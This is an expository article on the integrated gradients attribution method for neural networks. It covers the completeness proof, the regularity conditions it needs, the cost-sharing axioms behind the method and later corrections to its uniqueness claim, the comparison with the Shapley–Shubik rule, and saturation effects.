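# Integrated gradients: completeness, approximation error and the role of the Hessian

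## What integrated gradients computes and why its attributions add up

Integrated gradients explains a single output of a neural network. It compares the output at the input of interest with the output at a reference input, and divides the difference among the input's features, such as pixels or words. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image classifiers, a question classifier, a translation system and a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. The method needs no change to the network, only repeated calls to the gradient routine that every deep learning library already has, which probably explains much of its popularity. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on interactions between groups of image features, still ranks it among the most widely used methods of its kind.

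The attributions add up exactly to the change in the output, a property called completeness. This matters most when people use the score as a quantity rather than just picking the top label, because percentages of the score mean little unless the parts sum to the whole. For one molecule, for example, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms made up 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

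### One number per feature

The score to be explained is a function $F$ that takes $n$ numbers and returns one. A classifier has a score for every label, so $F$ is the score for one chosen label. In a language model, the $n$ numbers are the entries of the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words. The input $x$ is compared with a reference input $x'$, called the baseline. The attribution problem is to find numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the score at $x$, relative to $x'$.

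Integrated gradients needs a baseline because, as Sundararajan and colleagues argue, people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The baseline represents the absence of the cause. They use a black image for vision models and all-zero embeddings for text. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies the method to an Earth-system model, uses the climatological mean of each field, so its attributions divide up the difference between the model's output for actual conditions and for average ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other options, such as a random training example or a blurred copy of the image. The attributions depend on the baseline chosen, and no baseline is correct for every purpose.

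*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates why people want attributions with the case of an engineer whose model has put an invented fact into a summary. The engineer needs to know whether the invention came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words. Similarly, a safety researcher with a harmful output needs to know which part of the prompt triggered it.

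### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

The gradient of $F$ at a point is a list of $n$ slopes. Its $i$-th entry, $\partial_i F$, is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ increases and the other features stay fixed. The Hessian, $H$, is the $n \times n$ table of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ increases.

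A linear model has a constant gradient, so its Hessian is zero. If $\Delta = x - x'$ is the input difference, multiplying each slope by $\Delta_i$ gives attributions that sum to the change in output. Practitioners have long inspected linear models by multiplying each coefficient by its feature value, and the obvious extension to a neural network is to multiply each component of the gradient at $x$ by $\Delta_i$.

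It fails on a network with one input and one unit. Take

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Below $x = 1$ this function is just $f(x) = x$, with slope 1. From $x = 1$ onwards it is flat at 1. Now let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, and since there is only one feature, that feature must account for all of it. But the slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so slope times $\Delta$ gives the feature nothing.

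The second derivative at $x = 2$ is also 0, as is every higher one, so a more careful study of the neighbourhood of the input would not help. The slope at the baseline is no better: it is 1, and 1 times 2 is twice the actual rise. (The example also carries a warning about Hessians. The second derivative of $f$ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist, and yet the slope changes. In ReLU networks the change in the gradient can sit entirely in the kinks.)

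Larger networks also flatten out, and a feature can raise the score to a plateau where the gradient for that feature falls to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues report that in practice gradients highlight irrelevant features, and they show this on an image of a fireboat.

### Averaging the gradient along a line

Integrated gradients keeps the idea of slope times difference and replaces the slope at the input with an average slope. Move in a straight line from baseline to input, passing through the points $x' + \alpha\Delta$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Average the gradient over all those points, then multiply by $\Delta$, feature by feature:

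$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i F(x' + \alpha \Delta)\, d\alpha .$$

On the one-unit network, the line passes through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the input change of 2 gives the feature an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

A two-feature example shows how the method divides credit. Let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + x_1$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,3)$. The output goes from 0 to 8. The gradient is $(x_2 + 1,\; x_1)$, which at the point $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$ on the line equals $(3\alpha + 1,\; 2\alpha)$. Then

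$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 (3\alpha + 1)\, d\alpha = 2 \cdot \tfrac{5}{2} = 5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 3 \cdot 1 = 3,$$

and 5 plus 3 is 8. Using the gradient from either end of the line gives a wrong total:

| Gradient multiplied by $\Delta$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the baseline | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| at the input | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| averaged along the line | 5 | 3 | 8 |

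The term $x_1$ equals 2 at the input, and the feature $x_1$ gets all of that. The product term equals 6, and the two features split it evenly. The Hessian has 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it at every point, so each unit of $x_2$ adds one to the slope for $x_1$, and vice versa. Because the Hessian is constant, which is rare in real networks, the gradient changes at a steady rate along the line, and the averaged row of the table is exactly halfway between the other two.

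Because of the factor $\Delta_i$, a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input gets an attribution of zero, however much the network relies on it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that a black baseline therefore gives zero attribution to every black pixel, including those of the bird in a photograph of a blackbird.

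### The proof of completeness

The trick is to forget that there are $n$ features and watch the output along the line as a function of $\alpha$ alone. Define

$$g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha\Delta).$$

Then $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in $g$ is the integral of its derivative:

$$F(x) - F(x') = g(1) - g(0) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha .$$

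Next comes the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, feature $i$ moves at speed $\Delta_i$, and the output responds to that movement at the rate $\partial_i F$. Adding up the responses to all the features gives

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i \, \partial_i F(x' + \alpha\Delta).$$

Substitute this into the integral. The sum has finitely many terms, so it can move outside the integral, and each $\Delta_i$ is a constant, so it can move outside too:

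$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i F(x' + \alpha\Delta)\, d\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i .$$

In the two-feature example, $g(\alpha) = 6\alpha^2 + 2\alpha$, so $g'(\alpha) = 12\alpha + 2$. The chain rule gives the same derivative, $2(3\alpha + 1) + 3(2\alpha)$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 8.

The same argument works for any smooth path from baseline to input, with the path's velocity in place of $\Delta$, so every path method is complete. The path still affects how the total is divided between features, as Lerma and Lucas (2021) illustrate in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. For $F = x_1 x_2$ and a curve from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the attribution of $x_1$ is the area under the curve and that of $x_2$ is the area above it. The two areas fill the unit square, so they always sum to 1, but bending the curve changes each feature's share. In the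 running example, a path that first raises $x_1$ to 2 and then raises $x_2$ to 3 gives attributions of 2 and 6, instead of the straight line's 5 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line mainly on the grounds of symmetry between features.

### What the network has to satisfy

The proof requires that $g$ equal the integral of its own derivative and that the chain rule hold at almost every point of the line. Both conditions hold if $F$ has continuous derivatives. Networks with ReLU units or max pooling have kinks, so they need a more careful argument.

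Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for any $F$ that is "differentiable almost everywhere". Their footnote defines this as a continuous function whose partial derivatives are discontinuous only on a set of measure zero (a set with no volume). Lerma and Lucas object that this condition is too weak, and they are right for two reasons.

Completeness fails for Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1. It is flat on infinitely many intervals whose lengths add up to 1, so its slope is 0 except on a set of total length zero, where all the climbing happens. Integrating the slope gives 0, so the single feature would get an attribution of 0 even though the output rises by 1.

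The other case is much more ordinary. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink along the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. The diagonal has no area, so the function is differentiable almost everywhere in the plane. But the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs along the kink, and the partial derivatives don't exist at any point on it, so there is nothing to integrate. This happens, for example, when the baseline is black and a max-pooling unit covers two equally bright pixels.

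Absolute continuity rules out the staircase. A function $g$ is absolutely continuous if it has a derivative almost everywhere and integrating that derivative recovers the change in $g$, which the first step of the proof requires. If $F$ is Lipschitz along the line, meaning that its output never changes by more than a constant $K$ times the distance moved, then $g$ is absolutely continuous. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness assuming this condition and that $F$ is differentiable at almost every point of the path. The second assumption excludes cases like the diagonal.

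Common architectures meet the Lipschitz condition along the line from baseline to input. A continuous function made of finitely many smooth pieces, such as a ReLU network, is Lipschitz near every point. Traoré (2026) builds on this fact in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*. For the self-attention layers of transformers, the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that no single $K$ works for all inputs, because the bound grows with the size of the input, but that one exists within any bounded region. This is enough because the line from baseline to input is bounded.

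The remaining case is the diagonal, where the function has a kink. At a kink, software returns a slope set by convention, such as 0 for ReLU at 0. Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, prove that integrating these conventional values along any straight segment still gives the exact difference in output. Their result covers networks built from the usual activations, including ReLU, sigmoid and softplus. Completeness therefore holds even on the diagonal, though the individual attributions become somewhat arbitrary. If the library breaks ties in $\max$ in favour of the first argument, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0; if it splits ties evenly, each gets 1/2.

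In mixture-of-experts language models, by contrast, $F$ can jump. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores sub-networks called experts and sends each token only to the few with the highest scores. *ProbMoE* (2026), a paper on training these routers, notes that the selection stays constant within a region and switches abruptly where the ranking changes. Two experts with tied scores seldom compute the same thing, so the output generally jumps at the switch. An integral of slopes leaves out any jump. Suppose $F(x) = x$ below 1 and $F(x) = x + 1$ from 1 onwards. Going from 0 to 2 raises the output by 3, but the slope is 1 wherever it exists, so integrated gradients assigns only 2.

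Nguyen observed this in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open mixture-of-experts model, on 120 factual questions. When the model reselected its experts at each point along the path, the attributions summed to a value far from the true total. Holding the choice of experts (the routing) fixed reduced this error substantially. In a masked-diffusion language model, where no such switching happens on the path, the error shrank as the number of steps grew. However, the network with fixed routing is a different function from the original once the input moves away from $x$, and the attributions then describe that function.

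### Three questions that completeness leaves open

A computer approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at finitely many points and adding up the results. In *GNN-VIEW*, as elsewhere, using more points brings the total closer to the integral but takes longer.

An attribution doesn't always predict how much the output changes when a feature is removed. In the running example, $x_1$ has an attribution of 5, but setting $x_1$ back to 0 lowers the output by 8.

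Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions, even exact ones, as causal effects. Completeness alone also doesn't show that attributions describe the model, because a rule that assigned all 8 units to $x_1$ regardless of how the network computes its output would satisfy it.

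## The axioms and their origin in cost sharing

Completeness alone rules out few attribution methods, so Sundararajan and colleagues add further axioms, which are properties they think any attribution should have. They argue that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies them all. Most of the axioms come from economics, where people had used the same formula to divide costs since the 1970s. The argument for uniqueness does not carry over from costs to networks, but later authors repaired it with stronger axioms. Whether integrated gradients is the right rule for a given purpose depends largely on whether those axioms suit that purpose.

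### From telephone bills to neural networks

In *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), Aumann and Shapley study how to divide fairly a gain or cost that many players jointly produce. Under Shapley's earlier rule for a finite number of players, the players arrive one at a time in random order, and each pays the average amount by which their arrival raises the cost. In a non-atomic game, the players form a continuum and each has a negligible effect on the total. Demand for a telephone service is roughly like this if each minute of calling counts as a tiny player.

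The random order explains where the straight line comes from. Suppose a firm must serve $q_1$ minutes of local calls and $q_2$ minutes of long-distance calls, at a joint cost $C(q_1, q_2)$. Put all the minutes in a random order. When a fraction $\alpha$ of them has arrived, about the same fraction of each kind has arrived, so the demand so far is $(\alpha q_1, \alpha q_2)$. That is a point on the straight line from zero to full demand. The next minute of kind $i$ adds $\partial_i C(\alpha q)$ to the cost, and averaging over all arrival times gives a price per minute:

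$$p_i = \int_0^1 \partial_i C(\alpha q)\, d\alpha .$$

Multiplying the price by $q_i$ gives the integrated gradients formula with a baseline of zero. If the cost is the running example $x_1 x_2 + x_1$ and the demands are 2 and 3, the prices are 5/2 and 1, and the bills are 5 and 3.

Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) used these prices to set internal telephone billing rates. McLean, Pazgal and Sharkey (2004), in *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices*, credit them with turning the theory into a pricing mechanism. The next task was to justify choosing these prices over others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) recount in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that in 1982 Billera and Heath characterised the pricing rule through an idea of proportionality, and Mirman and Tauman gave a similar characterisation. Before the 2017 paper, Sundararajan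 had applied the cost-sharing approach to attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011).

Each kind of demand in cost sharing corresponds to a feature, and the amount demanded corresponds to that feature's change from the baseline. The cost corresponds to the network's output, and each cost share to an attribution. However, cost is zero when there is no demand and never falls as demand grows, while a network's output can have any value at the baseline and can fall as a feature increases.

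### Six axioms and the methods that fail them

Sensitivity (a) requires that if a baseline and an input differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The gradient violates this axiom on the one-unit network because the network's output is flat at the input. Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, also violate it, because they pass credit back through a ReLU unit only if the unit is active at the input.

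Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged. Training can end at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and an explanation shouldn't depend on which. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail here. Both work backwards through the layers, and in place of each unit's slope they use a ratio of finite changes between baseline and input. Slopes obey the chain rule, so the intermediate steps don't affect the result. Ratios of finite changes don't obey it in general. Take the two networks

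$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

which agree for every input. From $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$ the output rises from 0 to 1. In the first network the quantity inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and DeepLIFT's basic rule gives 1.5 and −0.5. In the second it goes from 0 to 1, the ratio is 1, and the rule gives 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

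Sensitivity (b) requires that a feature get zero attribution if the output doesn't depend on it. For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2$, $x_2$ gets zero whatever its value. Splitting the change in output evenly among all features violates this axiom. Economists call it the dummy axiom and use it to rule out cross-subsidies, such as a uniform postage rate under which people in cities help pay for rural delivery.

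Linearity requires the attributions for a model $aF + bG$ to be $a$ times those for $F$ plus $b$ times those for $G$, so the average of two models gets the average of their attributions. Heat maps of absolute values break this axiom. For example, $F = x_1$ and $G = -x_1$ sum to the zero function, but at $x_1 = 1$ their absolute attributions add up to 2 instead of 0. Methods that let the path depend on the model, as *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes, also break linearity in general, because $F$, $G$ and $F + G$ can each get a different path.

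Completeness rules out the obvious alternative of removing features one at a time and recording the drop in output. In the running example, the drops are 8 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$, which add up to 14, but the output is only 8. For integrated gradients, completeness implies sensitivity (a), because the factor $\Delta_i$ gives zero to every unchanged feature, so if only one feature changed, it must receive the whole difference. Sundararajan and colleagues present this implication as general. Lundstrom and colleagues correct this, since a complete method could credit the difference to a feature that did not change.

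The last axiom, symmetry preservation, applies when swapping two features never changes the output. If they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, they must get equal attributions. For $x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives them 0 and 1, so this axiom excludes it.

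### The 2017 uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues first claim that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, citing a theorem by Friedman. They then claim that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

Friedman's theorem, however, is about averages over paths. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, describes cost-sharing methods as "sums of path methods". An undated working paper by Friedman, *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, states more precisely that any additive method that satisfies the dummy axiom is a convex combination, possibly infinite, of path methods. A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

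This matters because averages of paths can also preserve symmetry. For $x_1 x_2$, averaging the path that raises $x_1$ first with the path that raises $x_2$ first gives each variable 1/2, just as the straight line does. Sundararajan and colleagues concede in a remark that, if averaging is allowed, other methods also satisfy all the axioms, including the Shapley–Shubik rule. So even if both steps were sound, they would single out integrated gradients only among methods that use one path.

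### Where the proof fails

The first step relies on Friedman's theorem, which covers only smooth cost functions that start at zero and never decrease, and only rules that never give anyone a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim is false without these restrictions. For example, $F = x_1 x_2$ is 0 at both the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,0)$. Suppose the path between them goes through $(0,1)$ and then $(1,1)$. The output stays at 0 on the first leg because $x_1$ is 0. On the second leg it rises by 1, and $x_1$ is credited with 1. On the third it falls by 1, and $x_2$ gets −1, even though $x_2$ has the same value in the baseline and the input.

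This method satisfies all four axioms of the first step, but it is not an average of monotone paths, which move each feature only from its baseline value towards its input value. On the unit square $F$ never falls when a feature rises, so no monotone path or average of monotone paths can produce a negative attribution here. Economists could ignore non-monotone paths because they had banned negative shares from the start. That ban makes no sense for a network whose output can fall. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether any method that isn't an average of paths, monotone or not, satisfies the four axioms.

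They close the gap with an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from baseline to input, no feature may get a negative attribution. The axiom doesn't directly cover functions that go up and down, but linearity extends it to them. For example, $F = -x_1 x_2$ falls on the unit square as either feature rises. Adding $x_1 + x_2$ gives a function whose slopes, $1 - x_2$ and $1 - x_1$, are never negative there. Friedman's theorem covers both this sum and $x_1 + x_2$ alone, so subtracting the attributions for $x_1 + x_2$ from those for the sum gives the attributions for $F$. This works for any smooth function on a bounded region because its slopes have a lower limit, so adding a steep enough linear function makes them all non-negative.

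Networks also have kinks, whereas Friedman's cost functions are smooth. Lundstrom and colleagues extend their result to networks with ReLU and max units, provided no appreciable length of the paths lies on the kinks. In economics, *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems* (Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984) had already treated costs that are only piecewise smooth. *Cost sharing* (Haimanko, 2001) proves that exactly one mechanism satisfies standard axioms on piecewise linear costs. A network of linear layers and ReLU units is also piecewise linear, so kinks seem a smaller obstacle than signs.

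The second step fails because symmetry preservation asks for too little. As Lerma and Lucas point out, it applies only when the two features share a baseline value and an input value. For every other pair of endpoints the path can bend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a compact example,

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + \Delta_i\, t^{\Delta_i^2}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

Two features with equal baseline values and equal input values move together along this path, so symmetry holds. But the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1, \tfrac12)$ is the curve $(t, \tfrac12 t^{1/4})$. For the function $x_1 x_2$, it attributes 0.4 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$, while the straight line attributes 0.25 to each.

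Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight-line path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* also claims symmetry for its method, which is used in practice: if two interchangeable features stay equal at every point of the path, their attributions are equal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a stronger symmetry axiom that covers features with different values, and found that paths other than the straight line still satisfy it.

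### Four repaired theorems

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four characterisations, each of which singles out integrated gradients by a different set of axioms.

| Distinctive axioms | Other axioms in the set |
|---|---|
| a single path, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b), non-decreasing positivity |
| proportionality, affine scale invariance | linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity |
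| symmetric monotonicity | linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) |
| fixed shares for products of powers, continuity of Taylor approximations | linearity |

Affine scale invariance means that changing an input's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the attributions if the model is adjusted to match. A path method that satisfies this axiom must use the same shape of path for every baseline and input, stretched to fit. Symmetry requires that shape to be a straight line in the cases it covers, and scale invariance extends this to all other cases. But the first set of axioms assumes a single path and gives no reason to reject an average over paths, such as the Shapley–Shubik rule.

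Proportionality applies when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. Each attribution must then be proportional to the feature's value, as when investors pool money and divide the return in proportion to what each put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this requirement looks more sensible for investments than for machine learning.

The fourth set starts from products such as $x_1^{100} x_2$ and extends the rule to other functions through their Taylor series, the polynomials that match a function's derivatives at the baseline. This extension requires the series to converge all the way to the input, which may not happen even for very smooth functions. For the sigmoid with baseline 0, the series converges only between $-\pi$ and $\pi$.

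The proof for the third set is modelled on one that Young published in 1985 for cost sharing. Symmetric monotonicity compares the ratio $A_i / \Delta_i$, the attribution of feature $i$ per unit of change, across features and across models. If the slope of $F$ for feature $i$ is at most the slope of $G$ for feature $j$ everywhere between baseline and input, then the ratio for $i$ in $F$ must not exceed the ratio for $j$ in $G$. Features that don't change get zero attribution. So if the two slopes are equal everywhere, the two ratios are equal.

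Let the baseline be zero and consider $F = x_1 x_2$. Its slope for $x_1$ is $x_2$. The function $G = x_2^2/2$ has the same slope for $x_2$, so the price of $x_1$ in $F$ equals the price of $x_2$ in $G$. Since $G$ doesn't depend on $x_1$, $x_1$ gets nothing by sensitivity (b), and by completeness $x_2$ gets all of $x_2^2/2$, at a price of $x_2/2$. The axioms therefore require that in $F$, $x_1$ gets $x_1$ times $x_2/2$, which is half the product, and $x_2$ gets the other half by completeness.

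The same move settles $x_1^{100} x_2$. Its slope for $x_2$ is $x_1^{100}$, which is also the slope of $x_1^{101}/101$ for $x_1$. The price is $x_1^{100}/101$, so $x_2$ gets 1/101 of the product and $x_1$ gets 100/101. In general, each feature's share of a product of powers is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. The integral gives the same shares: on the line from zero, a product with exponents $m_1, \dots, m_n$ that sum to $M$ has

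$$\mathrm{IG}_i = m_i\, F(x) \int_0^1 \alpha^{M-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{m_i}{M}\, F(x).$$

Linearity extends the agreement to all polynomials. For any other smooth $F$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem guarantees a polynomial $P$ whose slope for feature $i$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of the slope of $F$ over the whole region between baseline and input. The slopes of $P - \varepsilon x_i$ and $P + \varepsilon x_i$ lie on either side of the slope of $F$, so the price of feature $i$ in $F$ lies between its prices in these two polynomials, which differ by $2\varepsilon$. The price under integrated gradients lies within the same bounds. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the two prices are equal. To cover ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or restate the monotonicity axiom without derivatives.

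This proof depends entirely on comparing the price of one feature with the price of another. The comparison seems fair for two pixels on the same brightness scale, but it is hard to see why a year of age should be comparable to a dollar of income. Someone who objects to the comparison has little reason to find the theorem persuasive.

### The Shapley–Shubik rule

The Shapley–Shubik rule moves whole features in random order, each from its baseline value to its input value in one step. A feature's attribution is the average rise in the output when it moves, taken over all $n!$ orders. In the running example, $x_1$ adds 2 if it goes first and 8 if it goes second, so it gets 5, and $x_2$ gets 3. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions. The two rules agree on every function that is a sum of terms, each of which is either a product of distinct features or a function of one feature. *Axiomatic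 Attribution for Multilinear Functions* shows that only one method satisfies a list of standard cost-sharing axioms on this class, and that this uniqueness does not hold outside it.

Neural networks generally lie outside it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Along the line $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, $x_1$ is always the smaller feature, so only $x_1$ has a nonzero gradient, and integrated gradients assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Under the Shapley–Shubik rule, the first feature to jump to its input value has no effect because the other is still 0, and the second raises the output by 1. Each feature goes second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

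| Function | Input | Integrated gradients | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2 + x_1$ | $(2, 3)$ | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | $(1, 3)$ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | $(1, \tfrac12)$ | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| $x_1^{100} x_2$ | $(1, 1)$ | 100/101 and 1/101 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Sundararajan and colleagues think it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer for the minimum. Economists have found properties that distinguish the rules, but different properties favor different rules.

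Suppose $x_1$ stays at 1 and $x_2$ rises from 1/2 to 3. The output increases, but the attribution of $x_2$ falls from 1/2 to 0 under integrated gradients. Under the Shapley–Shubik rule, it rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Economists want a rule to be demand monotonic, so that nobody can lower their bill by asking for more. *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1999) shows that the only additive rules satisfying the dummy axiom, demand monotonicity and scale invariance are those that average over orders. Integrated gradients is scale invariant but does not average over orders, so it cannot be demand monotonic.

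On the other hand, integrated gradients doesn't depend on how finely one divides the features. Suppose we replace a single income feature $x_2$ with three features, wages, pensions and rent, and the model uses only their sum. If each of the three equals 1 and the output is the minimum of $x_1$ and the sum, integrated gradients still gives $x_1$ all the credit. Under the Shapley–Shubik rule, the three income features get credit only when $x_1$ comes first, which happens in a quarter of the orders. Their combined share drops from 1/2 to 1/4 although nothing about the person or the prediction has changed. This matters in cost sharing because an authority often can't stop people from splitting or merging their demands to pay less, as Bahel and Trudeau (2013) explain in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*. Sprumont (2005) characterised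 the Aumann–Shapley rule through constraints of this kind.

Integrated gradients also takes less computation than averaging over every order in which features can be switched from baseline to input. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and so 10,000! orders, which is too many to average over. Sampling the orders helps, but even one order takes 10,000 calls to the network, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues need 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. They add that an image with some pixels from the input and the rest from the baseline may be unlike anything in the training data. The same concern could apply to the faded images along the straight line that integrated gradients uses.

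Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and suggest using the distinctive axioms to judge where integrated gradients fits. It is unsuitable for someone who needs credit to grow with a feature's value, but it fits better than the Shapley–Shubik rule when the division into features reflects only how the inputs were recorded.

### Rotated coordinates

People who study the inside of a network often attribute the network's output to the activations of a hidden layer. These activations form a vector, and the choice of axes for it can be arbitrary. If we rotate the axes so that one of them points along $\Delta$, the baseline and input differ only in that coordinate. It then seems reasonable to give that coordinate the whole attribution.

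The straight line always passes this test, because it never leaves the direction of $\Delta$. To see that other monotone paths fail, let $u$ be the distance a point has travelled in the direction of $\Delta$ and $w$ its distance from the line, and take $F = u\,e^{-w^2}$. Write $U$ for the length of $\Delta$. On a monotone path $u$ never decreases, and integration by parts gives the combined attribution of all the directions perpendicular to $\Delta$:

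$$\int u \; d\big(e^{-w^2}\big) = U - \int_0^U e^{-w^2}\, du .$$

This error is positive unless the path stays on the line, so a path that leaves the line gives credit for part of the output to directions in which nothing changed. Because the error is never negative, averaging over paths can't cancel it. The argument therefore also excludes the Shapley–Shubik rule, which the 2017 axioms could not exclude.

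The argument starts from Friedman's theorem, so it needs non-decreasing positivity too. It also needs rotations of the axes to be meaningful. They may be for the activations of a hidden layer, though less so where each unit applies its own ReLU, which singles out the original axes. For a model that takes age and income, an axis made of 0.6 parts age and 0.8 parts income has no clear meaning, so I would not expect the argument to persuade there.

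### Is completeness worth having?

Some interpretability researchers object to completeness itself. Integrated gradients counts the slopes near the baseline as much as those near the input, and they see no reason to care how the model behaves near a blank image or a zero vector. They suspect that no sensible rule makes the attributions sum to the change in the model's output between baseline and input. Defenders reply that without a fixed total the numbers aren't really attributions, because their size has no set relation to the output. Theorems about what complete and linear methods cannot reveal partly support the critics.

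In the running example, removing each feature separately lowers the output by 8 and 6, so two attributions that sum to 8 cannot match both drops. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing one feature can measure it by removing that feature and running the network again, which also takes less computation than integrating. Completeness is useful to people who have to divide a total, such as an insurer explaining to a customer how much each item in a credit record changed the premium.

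## Choosing the output score, the baseline and the path

Integrated gradients requires the user to choose an output score, a baseline and a path from the baseline to the input. Completeness holds for any choice, so satisfying it doesn't show that the choice was good. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that axioms of this kind may not be enough to make an explanation useful.

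### Logit or probability

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called the logit $z_c$. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $y_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. With two classes, the probability of one class is the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is its logit minus the other class's logit.

If a single feature $x$ moves from 0 to 1 and the logit difference is $z = 40x - 10$, the logit difference rises from −10 to 30 at a constant rate. The probability rises from almost 0 to almost 1, but 90% of that rise happens between $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\alpha = 0.32$. On the rest of the path the sigmoid is saturated, meaning nearly flat.

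With one feature, that feature gets the whole change either way. With several, saturation can affect how they share it. By the chain rule, the attributions for the probability are

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \sigma'(z)\, \partial_i z \, d\alpha ,$$

and $\sigma'(z)$ is close to zero outside the short stretch where the probability rises. Only the slopes of $z$ within that stretch count for much. Let $z = -10 + 20x_1 + 20x_2^3$, with both features moving from 0 to 1. Attributing $z$ gives each feature 20. But the probability passes 1/2 at $\alpha \approx 0.42$, when the cubic term has hardly grown, so attributing the probability gives about 65% to $x_1$ and 35% to $x_2$. If $z$ were linear in the features, the percentages would be the same for both scores.

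Logits also flatten out in real networks. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) tracked the logit of the labelled class on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. In Inception-v3, the logit completed 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the path, on average. By completeness, the attributions from the remaining 72% sum to only a tenth of the total. Yet the attribution vector from that part was about 2.5 times as long as the one from the first part, because large positive and negative attributions cancelled in the sum. The first part alone also ranked pixels better than the full path in a test that removed pixels and measured the effect on the output. The paper recommends plotting the output along the path, which takes little compute and would reveal the problem.

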